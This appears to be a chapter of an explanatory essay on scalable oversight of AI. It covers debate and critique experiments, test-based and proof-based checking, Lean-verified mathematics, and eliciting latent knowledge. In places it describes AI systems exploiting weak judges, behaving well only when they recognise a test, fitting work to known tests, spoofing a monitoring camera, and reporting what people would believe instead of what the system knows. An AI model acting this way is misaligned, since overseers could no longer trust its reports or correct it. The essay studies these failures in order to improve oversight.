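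In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI first tested criticism on its own. A model wrote critiques to help the people evaluating its answers. With this help, people found more flaws, including serious ones, in about the same time, and gave the answers lower ratings. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. Later work extended this to code and found that critics sometimes invent problems, so evaluators have to check the critiques too.

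In early tests with people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates with one or two turns of argument per side did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. Longer exchanges did help in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hired debaters, some from a university debating team, who could read a whole story and quote from it to judges who could not read it. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, the wrong one half of the time, and the judge could ask questions.

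Michael and colleagues also compared human debaters with the less skilled AI debaters of 2023. Judges did better in debates when the debaters were more skilled, but worse in consultancies when the consultant was. Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on human verifiers that many of the mistakes in consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that a consultant would leave out.

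In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of story. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after reading the debates, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used no hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technical topics that few of them would know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants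 began with a false belief about the general topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, whereas consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people being right before and 53 after. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group started below 50%, and accuracy would also have moved towards 50% if people had changed their minds at random. The final score of 53 out of 92 is also not clearly better than chance.

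The other experiments in the paper strengthen the evidence that debate helps judges. Two further sets of participants read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Among all participants who judged the statement they had read about, 157 of 324 were right before the debate and 190 afterwards, a rise from 48% to 59%. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a judge who is wrong 41% of the time is still a poor safeguard. However, the difference between 59% and the consultancy group's 49% could be due to chance.

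Among judges who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. An overseer could therefore accept the verdicts she is sure of and get more help with the rest. Combining judges also improved accuracy. Small groups reached the right verdict 62.5% of the time when they took a vote and 65.3% when they gave confident members more weight. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards.

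### When the judge is a model

Most recent debate experiments replace the human judge with a weaker model because it costs less. Carro and colleagues tried this with the same debates, and the results varied widely between models. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Results from one model judge may therefore not apply to another, let alone to people.

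Experiments with models can still show what makes criticism useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a grid puzzle and another say whether it agreed with the solution, and why. A weaker model, acting as judge, saw the problem and the solution and had to decide whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the solver defend its solution without a critic.

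The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five combinations of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two combinations.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them. In one of the failed combinations, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The two conditions held or failed together in all five combinations, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

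One critique was enough in the successful combinations, where the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time after the researchers removed the later rounds of argument. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that defended its own solution did not produce the same gain. The bakery owner may get most of the benefit from one review by a second system, as long as she tries the link herself. If she only decides which system sounds more competent, she is making the same mistake as the judges that stopped checking.

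The two systems may not need to be opponents either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two models work together to resolve their disagreement. In 10 of 12 comparisons, small models judged the results of this method more accurately than they judged debates. However, the method can miss a mistake that both models share, because they have no disagreement about it to resolve.

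### Persuasive debaters

The most common objection to debate is that people reward whoever argues best. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In experiments by Michael and Khan and their colleagues, better debaters made judges more accurate, which supports this assumption. But those judges could read quotations from the story, and a fluent lie is easier to refute when the opponent can quote the passage that contradicts it.

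*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its debaters follow a fixed plan for the facts and conclusion of each speech, and a separate plan for its style. If the style plan affects a judge's verdict, the verdict depends on something irrelevant to the truth.

Training could make this worse, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn whatever wins. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved answers to mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 experiment they cite, debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on a model's ratings. Debate may therefore be harder to exploit than a single rating but still not be safe.

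One proposed remedy is a jury, since a trick that works on one judge may not work on all of them. The votes in the human experiment fit this idea. But copies of one model make a poor jury. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges from different models, who did not have to agree, improved from 58% to 64% through discussion.

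### Hidden texts

A second objection is that the early successes show only that debaters are good at finding quotations. A judge who has not read the story learns something from every passage the debaters quote, and might do as well with a search engine. In a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered directly.

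Newer results partly address this. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment saw the whole problem, and criticism still helped some of them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see, and the human judges still improved. But the debaters knew more than the judges, so the judges may have learned facts from the debate as well as detected bad arguments.

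A hidden text is sometimes realistic. The bakery owner has the code for her website but can't read it, so it might as well be hidden from her. Unlike the judges, though, she can't understand a quotation, even a line of code that would settle the dispute for a programmer. The critic has to turn it into something she can see, such as another customer's address on her phone.

### Disputes that stay large

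A critic can narrow a dispute only if it can find the false step. Suppose a system argues for a false conclusion in 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic may have good reason to reject the conclusion but be unable to find the mistake. If it picks a step at random, it will pick a sound one 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will side with the system. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument. The system may also be unable to find the mistake, so it can produce such an argument without deliberately hiding anything.

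In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce this danger. The critic estimates how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to find the false step, and the system has to show that those estimates are inconsistent. The guarantee depends on further assumptions, including that tiny changes in these probabilities would not change the conclusion.

Other disputes have no single false step. In Ought's experiments with film reviews, the problem was often missing evidence, which a critic could not show by quoting the review. A critic allowed to explain its objection can say what is missing, but the judge may have to read the whole review to confirm it.

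Some disagreements are about what the overseer wants. Two systems might argue over whether the bakery's customers should have to create an account before ordering. They can narrow the factual part to how many customers give up at that page, which the owner can look up. She still has to decide how many lost orders she would accept to have her regular customers' details on file.

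## Demonstrations, tests and machine-checked proofs

An overseer who judges a dispute still has to follow some reasoning, even when a critic has narrowed the dispute to one claim. Sometimes she can avoid this by showing the system how she does a job, having the system show her that its product works, or having a program she trusts check the work.

### Showing the system what to do

Suppose the bakery owner wants the agent to answer customers' emails. She would struggle to write down how she does it, but she can give the agent two thousand of her old replies. From these it can learn that she offers a replacement before a refund and never promises a delivery time on a Saturday, although she has never put either rule into words. Examples can therefore convey what she knows but would have left out of her instructions, though not what she hasn't yet decided, such as how to respond when a customer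 cancels a cake that is already in the oven.

The simplest way to learn from examples is imitation, in which developers train the system to predict what the person did. Let sᵢ be the situation in one example, aᵢ the person's action, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) the probability that the system gives to that action. Training raises this score:

Score = Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The score is highest when the system's probabilities match the owner's habits, including her bad ones. Suppose she handles a certain complaint well 90% of the time and badly 10% of the time. A system with the same habits scores −0.33 per example on average, while one that handles the complaint well 99% of the time scores −0.47, so training would push the better system back towards her mistakes. A better response she has never thought of would also lower the score.

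A system that learns from a person's examples can do somewhat better work than the examples contain. If it always takes the action it considers the person most likely to take, it avoids her occasional slips. If it learns from many people, it may also have a combination of skills that no single person has. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers what goal the person was pursuing and then looks for better ways to reach it. But it has to guess which of her habits were choices and which were limitations. If she always answers complaints after two days, her old emails won't show whether she wants tempers to cool or is just busy.

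Choosing between two results is easier for the overseer than producing one. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody could have demonstrated by steering its joints. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour.

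From choices like these, a model learns a score r for each result, usually by assuming that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the person should prefer it 88% of the time. The system can then search for results that score higher than any the person has seen, so comparisons, unlike imitation, can guide it toward work she couldn't do herself. Each comparison provides less information than a demonstration, because a choice between two emails is a single yes or no, while a written reply shows every word she would use. Wu and colleagues used both comparisons and demonstrations in their work on book summaries.

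The learned score is only as reliable as the person's judgment, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed how training can exploit flaws in that judgment. A comparison also doesn't establish that either result is good enough. The owner may pick the better of two websites when both would let a stranger read her customers' addresses.

### What 300 clean trials establish

An acceptance test is a set of trials that a product must pass before a buyer accepts it. The bakery owner could count how many of the agent's test orders arrive correctly.

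Let p be the chance that an order fails. If failures are independent, all n test orders succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. When they all do succeed, she can rule out, at the usual 95% level, every value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty clean orders put the upper bound on the failure rate near 10%, and 300 put it near 1%. To get it down to one in 10,000, she would need 30,000 clean orders. The true rate may be far below the bound, but a shop that loses one order in every 200 would still have a 22% chance of passing the 300-order test.

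If one of the 300 orders fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Once the agent repairs the fault, the owner can't rely on the 299 orders that passed, because they ran on the old version and the repair may have broken something. She should have the agent run all 300 again.

The calculation applies only to the mix of orders she tried. Suppose that in one order out of 5,000, two customers compete for the last cake, and the site always sells it to both. Three hundred ordinary test orders have about a 6% chance of including such a case. The 1% bound would still be correct, since the site fails far less often than that, but it doesn't account for how serious each failure is. If the owner thinks of this case, she can test it with two phones. A thief is a harder problem, because he doesn't place ordinary orders. He looks for the one web address that exposes her customers' data, and she can't tell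 from the failure rate among ordinary orders whether he will find it.

More trials also don't reveal harm that comes later. If the site charges the wrong tax rate on some cakes, every test order still goes through, and the tax office may notice two years later.

Trials mislead most when the product behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. Suppose an AI system recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise fails 10% of the time. It will fail 1% of its tests and 10% of its real jobs. Running more of the same tests would only measure the 1% more precisely. An overseer can make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or check a random sample of real jobs afterwards.

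A system can also fit itself to a test without detecting that it is being tested. If the owner gives the agent her list of test orders, it may build a site that handles those orders and little else. To guard against this, she can keep some of them back.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers write automated tests, small programs that run software and compare the result with the expected one. Researchers have used such tests to measure AI coding ability, most prominently in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, the model receives the report and the code but not the tests. Its change passes if the tests that failed because of the problem now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do.

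A project's maintainers look at more than tests when they decide whether to accept a change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Research Update* (2025) that agents' working code for 18 real tasks often wasn't usable as it stood, because it lacked tests of its own or was poorly written or formatted. In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change.

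The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of them, so experts aren't a perfect standard either. METR therefore expressed the models' approval rates as a share of that 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

Even after this allowance, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score. Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke another part of the program or didn't solve the reported problem, which the tests had missed.

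The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. But METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR does not claim that the gap reflects a fixed limit on what models can do.

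In June 2026 the AI company Cognition published a benchmark that holds newer models to a stricter standard. More than 20 maintainers helped set the conditions a change must meet before they would accept it. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. That score doesn't separate changes that failed ordinary tests from changes that passed them, so it doesn't show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

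Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this can happen with tests from open-source projects, because programmers wrote them to check one particular repair and a different one may also work. METR found little of this when it had maintainers look at failed attempts on 27 problems. The maintainers found an acceptable attempt for only one of the problems.

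The rejections matter to the bakery owner in different ways. Long-winded code may run her shop well and become expensive only when she wants to change something. A change that breaks another part of the site without her noticing could lose her orders next week. She would see the same passed tests in both cases.

### Proving instead of testing

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, including those that tests never try. There are 256^1,000 possible files of just 1,000 bytes, so nobody could test a file-compression program on all of them. De Moura, who designed the proof-checking language Lean, describes in the slides for his talk *Lean* (2026) how a general-purpose AI rewrote a widely used compression library in that language. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

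Somebody has to decide what "correct" means. For a compression program, a natural requirement is that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets that requirement. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does, even though users also want a compression program to make files smaller.

In Lean, a person or an AI writes a statement and then a proof, in which each step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof) and results already proved. A small program called the kernel checks the steps. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as needing no trust. It makes no difference whether a proof's author is honest or understands the subject. The prover-verifier games trained small models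 to resist persuasive wrong solutions, but persuasiveness has no effect on a kernel without bugs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

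Alpöge released some 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 12 working years to read them. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all the arguments. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as noting that no human fully understands them.

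It took the Lean community one day to certify the proof. Its joint statement with the community around Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which IT之家 (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？*, sets out four criteria:

| Criterion | How the communities met it |
|---|---|
| The statement is the real Riemann hypothesis | Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
| The files compile | Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof |
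| The files prove that statement and not another | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers accepted the exported proof |

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. By the end of November a team of mathematicians had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and judged it correct, as Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. Their version is about 230 times shorter. At five seconds a line, a person could read it in under three weeks, though reading it that fast would not mean understanding it. Rubinstein has also published a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), but the explanation was not needed to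 establish that the hypothesis is true.

### What people still had to read

The checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the conclusion is the one people care about. In *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. For example, someone could restrict the statement to numbers with a real part above 1. Mathematicians have known for more than a century how to prove that the zeta function has no zeros there, so "every zero has a real part of 1/2" would be true only because there are no zeros to check.

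Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read in a minute: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition that s is not 1 looks suspicious to a newcomer, and a reader has to know quite a lot to see why it is harmless. The zeta function ordinarily has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The condition stops that value from affecting the statement.

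The reader also has to trust the definitions, since a faulty definition of the zeta function would change what the statement means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes an earlier project that added the zeta function and related functions to Mathlib, together with the statement of the hypothesis and a proof of a classical theorem about primes. Proving known theorems from a definition gives evidence that the definition is right. Because the statement was in the library before the proof existed, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier one. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also used the new proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

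Lean lets users add their own axioms, including false ones, and its "sorry" command skips a proof. An author who added an axiom contradicting the others could prove anything. Another command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. One of these allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Sutherland found only the standard three.

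### Can the checker be wrong?

Lean's kernel is software and has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because of a fault in the kernel. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the fault. In September they fixed three more faults that could have let false proofs through (Lean, 2026). AI systems had found all three by attacking the kernel.

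The usual protection is to run several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. In the terms of Goldman's proof, the second checker's agreement adds a lot because it doesn't simply follow the first. But running several checkers protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. The July release notes for Lean (2026) record that Kumar also combined the kernel's bug with an unrelated one in a separate checker, nanoda, so that a single false proof could pass both.

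For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used two further checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. They ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere. After these checks, a mistake in the 17 million lines is much less likely than one in an ordinary published proof that a few referees have read.

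### The same thing for a bakery

The people who certified the proof checked that the right statement had been proved, without following the proof itself. They read a few lines with great care and left millions of others to machines. An overseer could check work she commissions in the same way, if somebody can write down what she needs.

The bakery owner might ask for a proof that the website sends an order's delivery address only in reply to requests from the customer who placed that order or from staff. She can understand that statement, and a proof of it would cover requests a thief might invent as well as ordinary ones.

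But "customer" needs a definition. If the program counts anyone who opens a confirmation link as the customer, the proof succeeds even though a stranger who changes the last digit of a link can read someone else's address. The proof also depends on assumptions about the world, such as that staff keep their passwords secret and that the hosting company's computers run the program as written. A checker can list these assumptions but can't test whether they are true.

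She also can't read Lean, the language the checker uses, so she can't confirm for herself that the formal specification matches what she asked for in English. Specialists had already vetted the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has vetted a definition of "customer" for her shop. She could pay a programmer to compare the two versions, which would take far less time than examining the whole site. Or she could have a second system translate the Lean back into English without seeing her original, then compare the two, as the journalist with the astronaut spreadsheet did. Wentworth's complaint that writing a formal specification takes as much work as writing the code matters somewhat less when an AI does the writing. She still has to notice what the specification leaves out, because a proof about addresses doesn't show whether two customers can buy the same cake.

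### Work with no such test

Some work can't be tested or proved correct. If the agent advises the owner to open a second shop and she does, she will learn how that shop fares, but not how she would have fared without it. A contract may look sound for ten years only because no dispute arises. A history of the town can get every date right and still be unfair to the people in it. Most of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research can't be tested or proved either.

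A capable system can raise a substitute measure, such as how many readers liked the history or how confident the adviser was, without improving the work. The owner does better to check the parts that can be tested, such as the rent on the second shop, the number of people who walk past it and the price of the ovens. She still has to judge, without a test, how much each of these should count and whether the agent has left out something that matters more.

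## When the system's ideas have no counterpart in the overseer's

The mission controller could learn in one sentence why her route for the rover would fail, because she already knew what a battery was and lacked only a fact. Questions, summaries and debates all depend on the overseer already having the relevant concepts. So do formal specifications, because somebody has to write them in terms that people understand. A system far more capable than any person might make plans based on concepts that no person has.

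Such an idea is hard to illustrate, since anyone who could describe it would already have it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy instead in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and he writes short memoirs for the humans. He assumes that the humans obey, and asks what the ants could request that would turn out well for them.

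### Serving the ants

In the first memoir, the humans do jobs that ants understand, such as spearing anteaters and building excellent bridges for the colony. When the ants begin dying of a disease, the humans keep building bridges. Ants have no concept of infection and could not have asked the humans to study it, so the humans never did, and the ants get none of the benefits of science.

The ants could instead give the humans a goal and leave the means to them. In another memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms that cover much of the land. They release each anteater beside a colony and spear it, usually before it has eaten many ants. Writers on AI often warn about badly chosen goals, and their standard example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People can see in advance how that might happen, but the ants could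 not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

In several memoirs, the humans follow safer rules, and each time a fungus infects the ants. If the humans may study freely but must act only as before, they identify the fungus but do nothing about it. If they may only inform the ants, they can tell them where food and predators are but cannot explain infection, so the colonies have no defence. Some researchers have proposed building AI that only answers questions. Conitzer thinks such an AI might be far less useful than it could have been, even if it worked as intended.

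If the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away and keep others from following. They can't use an antifungal drug, because ants would not recognise it, so many colonies collapse.

The ants might do better by protecting a few things they care about and letting the humans do anything else. In the memoir where they try this, nobody may alter an ant hill. The humans fill Mars with laboratories, guard against new diseases and work on steering the Earth to safety as the sun changes. The ants survive, but they can never settle on another planet, because that would require slightly different ant hills.

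In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Its members disagree about this decision, and Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would no longer be the same kind of creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

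Ants could judge a drug without understanding it by seeing that the colony is alive, just as anyone could see that the astronauts had come home from the Moon. This answers a good part of the argument, since under the rule against unfamiliar actions the ants miss out on a result they would recognise. But results can also mislead, as in the case of the anteater farm. A colony that sees humans kill every anteater that comes near sees good results but has no idea where the anteaters come from.

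### Whether people are in the ants' position

These methods may fail for an AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Conitzer suggests that many able researchers still work on them because they often have a different kind of AI in mind.

Conitzer sees little reason to be confident that AI will end up only somewhat beyond people, with any one of its ideas within reach of a talented person after a lifetime of study. Conitzer notes that humans appeared very recently, so they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence, and that physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

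He thinks researchers are more likely worried about systems that far surpass people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but remain inferior in others. A system that merely imitates people, with little understanding, could also be dangerous if it worked fast enough and on a large enough scale. People could still describe what they wanted from such systems.

Other researchers might hope for help from an AI that could build a superintelligent one, but Conitzer points out that it would probably know as little as they do about how things look to its successor. Or the AI may understand everything except what it is like to be a person, much as a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room may know all about colour vision without knowing what red looks like. People could then tell it something it could not find out alone.

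Conitzer thinks current methods are worth having for these cases, but that researchers should be clearer about which case they are working on.

Unlike ants, people can also invent concepts, write them down and teach them, which weakens the analogy. Infection is a concept that people once lacked. No person fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people wrote the statement it proves, and a team of mathematicians has already made the proof much shorter.

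### Alignment as translation

Wentworth, who doubts that an ignorant client can outsource alignment research, also describes alignment as a problem of translation. Suppose software had enough computing power and information to predict the physical world almost perfectly, atom by atom. People would still have to specify what they wanted from it, and they think in terms of things like healthy trees and living cats rather than atoms. A model of atoms can predict everything correctly without containing either concept.

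He compares this to an English speaker who needs help from people who speak only Korean. Ordinary programming is like translating each sentence by hand. Training on examples is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to people who don't know they are supposed to be learning a language. Paying them for good translations works only if someone can recognise a good translation.

The overseer could have the AI translate, but the AI can't help translate the first request, "please learn this language", which must reach it in a form that it interprets correctly. A small error in that request might be enough to spoil the translations that follow. For example, "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" usually get the same answer, so a mix-up between them could go unnoticed until a case where the answers differ.

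Critics replied that an AI would probably use ideas at many levels, as people do, and that some would match human ones. Wentworth accepts that an AI may have ideas about things larger than atoms, but he expects these to match people's only where the structure of the world leads any observer to divide it up in the same way.

Another critic thought that people could avoid about 95% of the trouble by making the AI act slowly and reversibly, since they would then see bad translations and correct them. Wentworth expects most of the danger to lie in the other 5%, in rare cases that seldom come up in testing. Their disagreement depends largely on how the dangerous cases are distributed, and neither had data on that.

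A system can learn how people use a word and still answer questions with what people would believe, even when its own calculations support a different answer. So although current language models use words such as "tree" and "cat" much as people do, this doesn't show that translating their ideas into ours is almost solved.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this possibility with an example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The diamond's owner cannot operate the machinery, but she can watch the room through a camera. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The owner judges some of these predicted videos, and a model learns to imitate her judgments. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted videos the model rates highly.

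Some of the thousands of possible sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a picture in front of the camera. Both kinds produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so she approves both. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently clever plan could defeat those too.

The predictor must have represented the trick somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the theft. This knowledge is latent, meaning it is inside the model but not in the output. To extract it, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

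Two different kinds of reporter would do well in that training. One is a direct translator, which finds what the predictor has calculated and puts it into human terms. This may take work, because the predictor may have no single entry for the diamond. If it records what is at each point in space, the translator has to search those points. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

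| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a false picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The human simulator and the direct translator differ only in the third row, which the training data cannot include because the people supplying the answers would get it wrong. If people also mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator.

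Christiano and colleagues looked for a remedy through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it would fail. Suppose one person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the case correctly, although a second person watching would be fooled. This label penalizes a reporter that imitates the watcher, but not one that imitates a more careful watcher who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on a property of transistors no human knows about.

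AI assistants could teach people about transistors, perhaps through debate or by dividing up the research. Christiano and colleagues argue that these methods might not be enough even if they worked perfectly. Training finds whatever patterns improve a model's predictions, and turning those patterns into science people can understand may take far more computing power. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds the way it does.

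People could also try to replace their own model of the world with the predictor's, but the predictor's might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". They would then predict the video very well and still not know whether they had been robbed.

The developers might instead penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator needs a model of human reasoning and a translator needs only something like a dictionary. This fails if the predictor is so large and strange that the dictionary is more complicated than the model of human reasoning. A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so developers could reward reporters that give different answers. That reward alone would not ensure that the answers differed for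 the right reason.

All of this concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could think of any plausible case in which it would fail, so they did not show that honest reporters are hard to train in practice. They also expected that, with enough time to study the predictor's calculations, people might find the right translation obvious once someone found it.

### Learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

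Researchers can use chess to test whether a machine's ideas differ from people's. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The human concepts may have disappeared in those layers, or the model may represent them in a form the researchers' method could not detect.

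*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract such ideas and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search that tries possible continuations.

The researchers picked positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the network's activity along the continuation AlphaZero chose with its activity along worse ones. They treated a concept as a direction in that activity, a list of weights v that gives the chosen plan a higher score at every step:

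Minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity t moves into the chosen plan and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in a rejected one. Minimising the sum sets most weights to zero, which leaves only the features that matter. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the condition as printed, so in practice it needs a minimum margin.)

Many such directions are useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some of those examples and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates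 would pass both filters.

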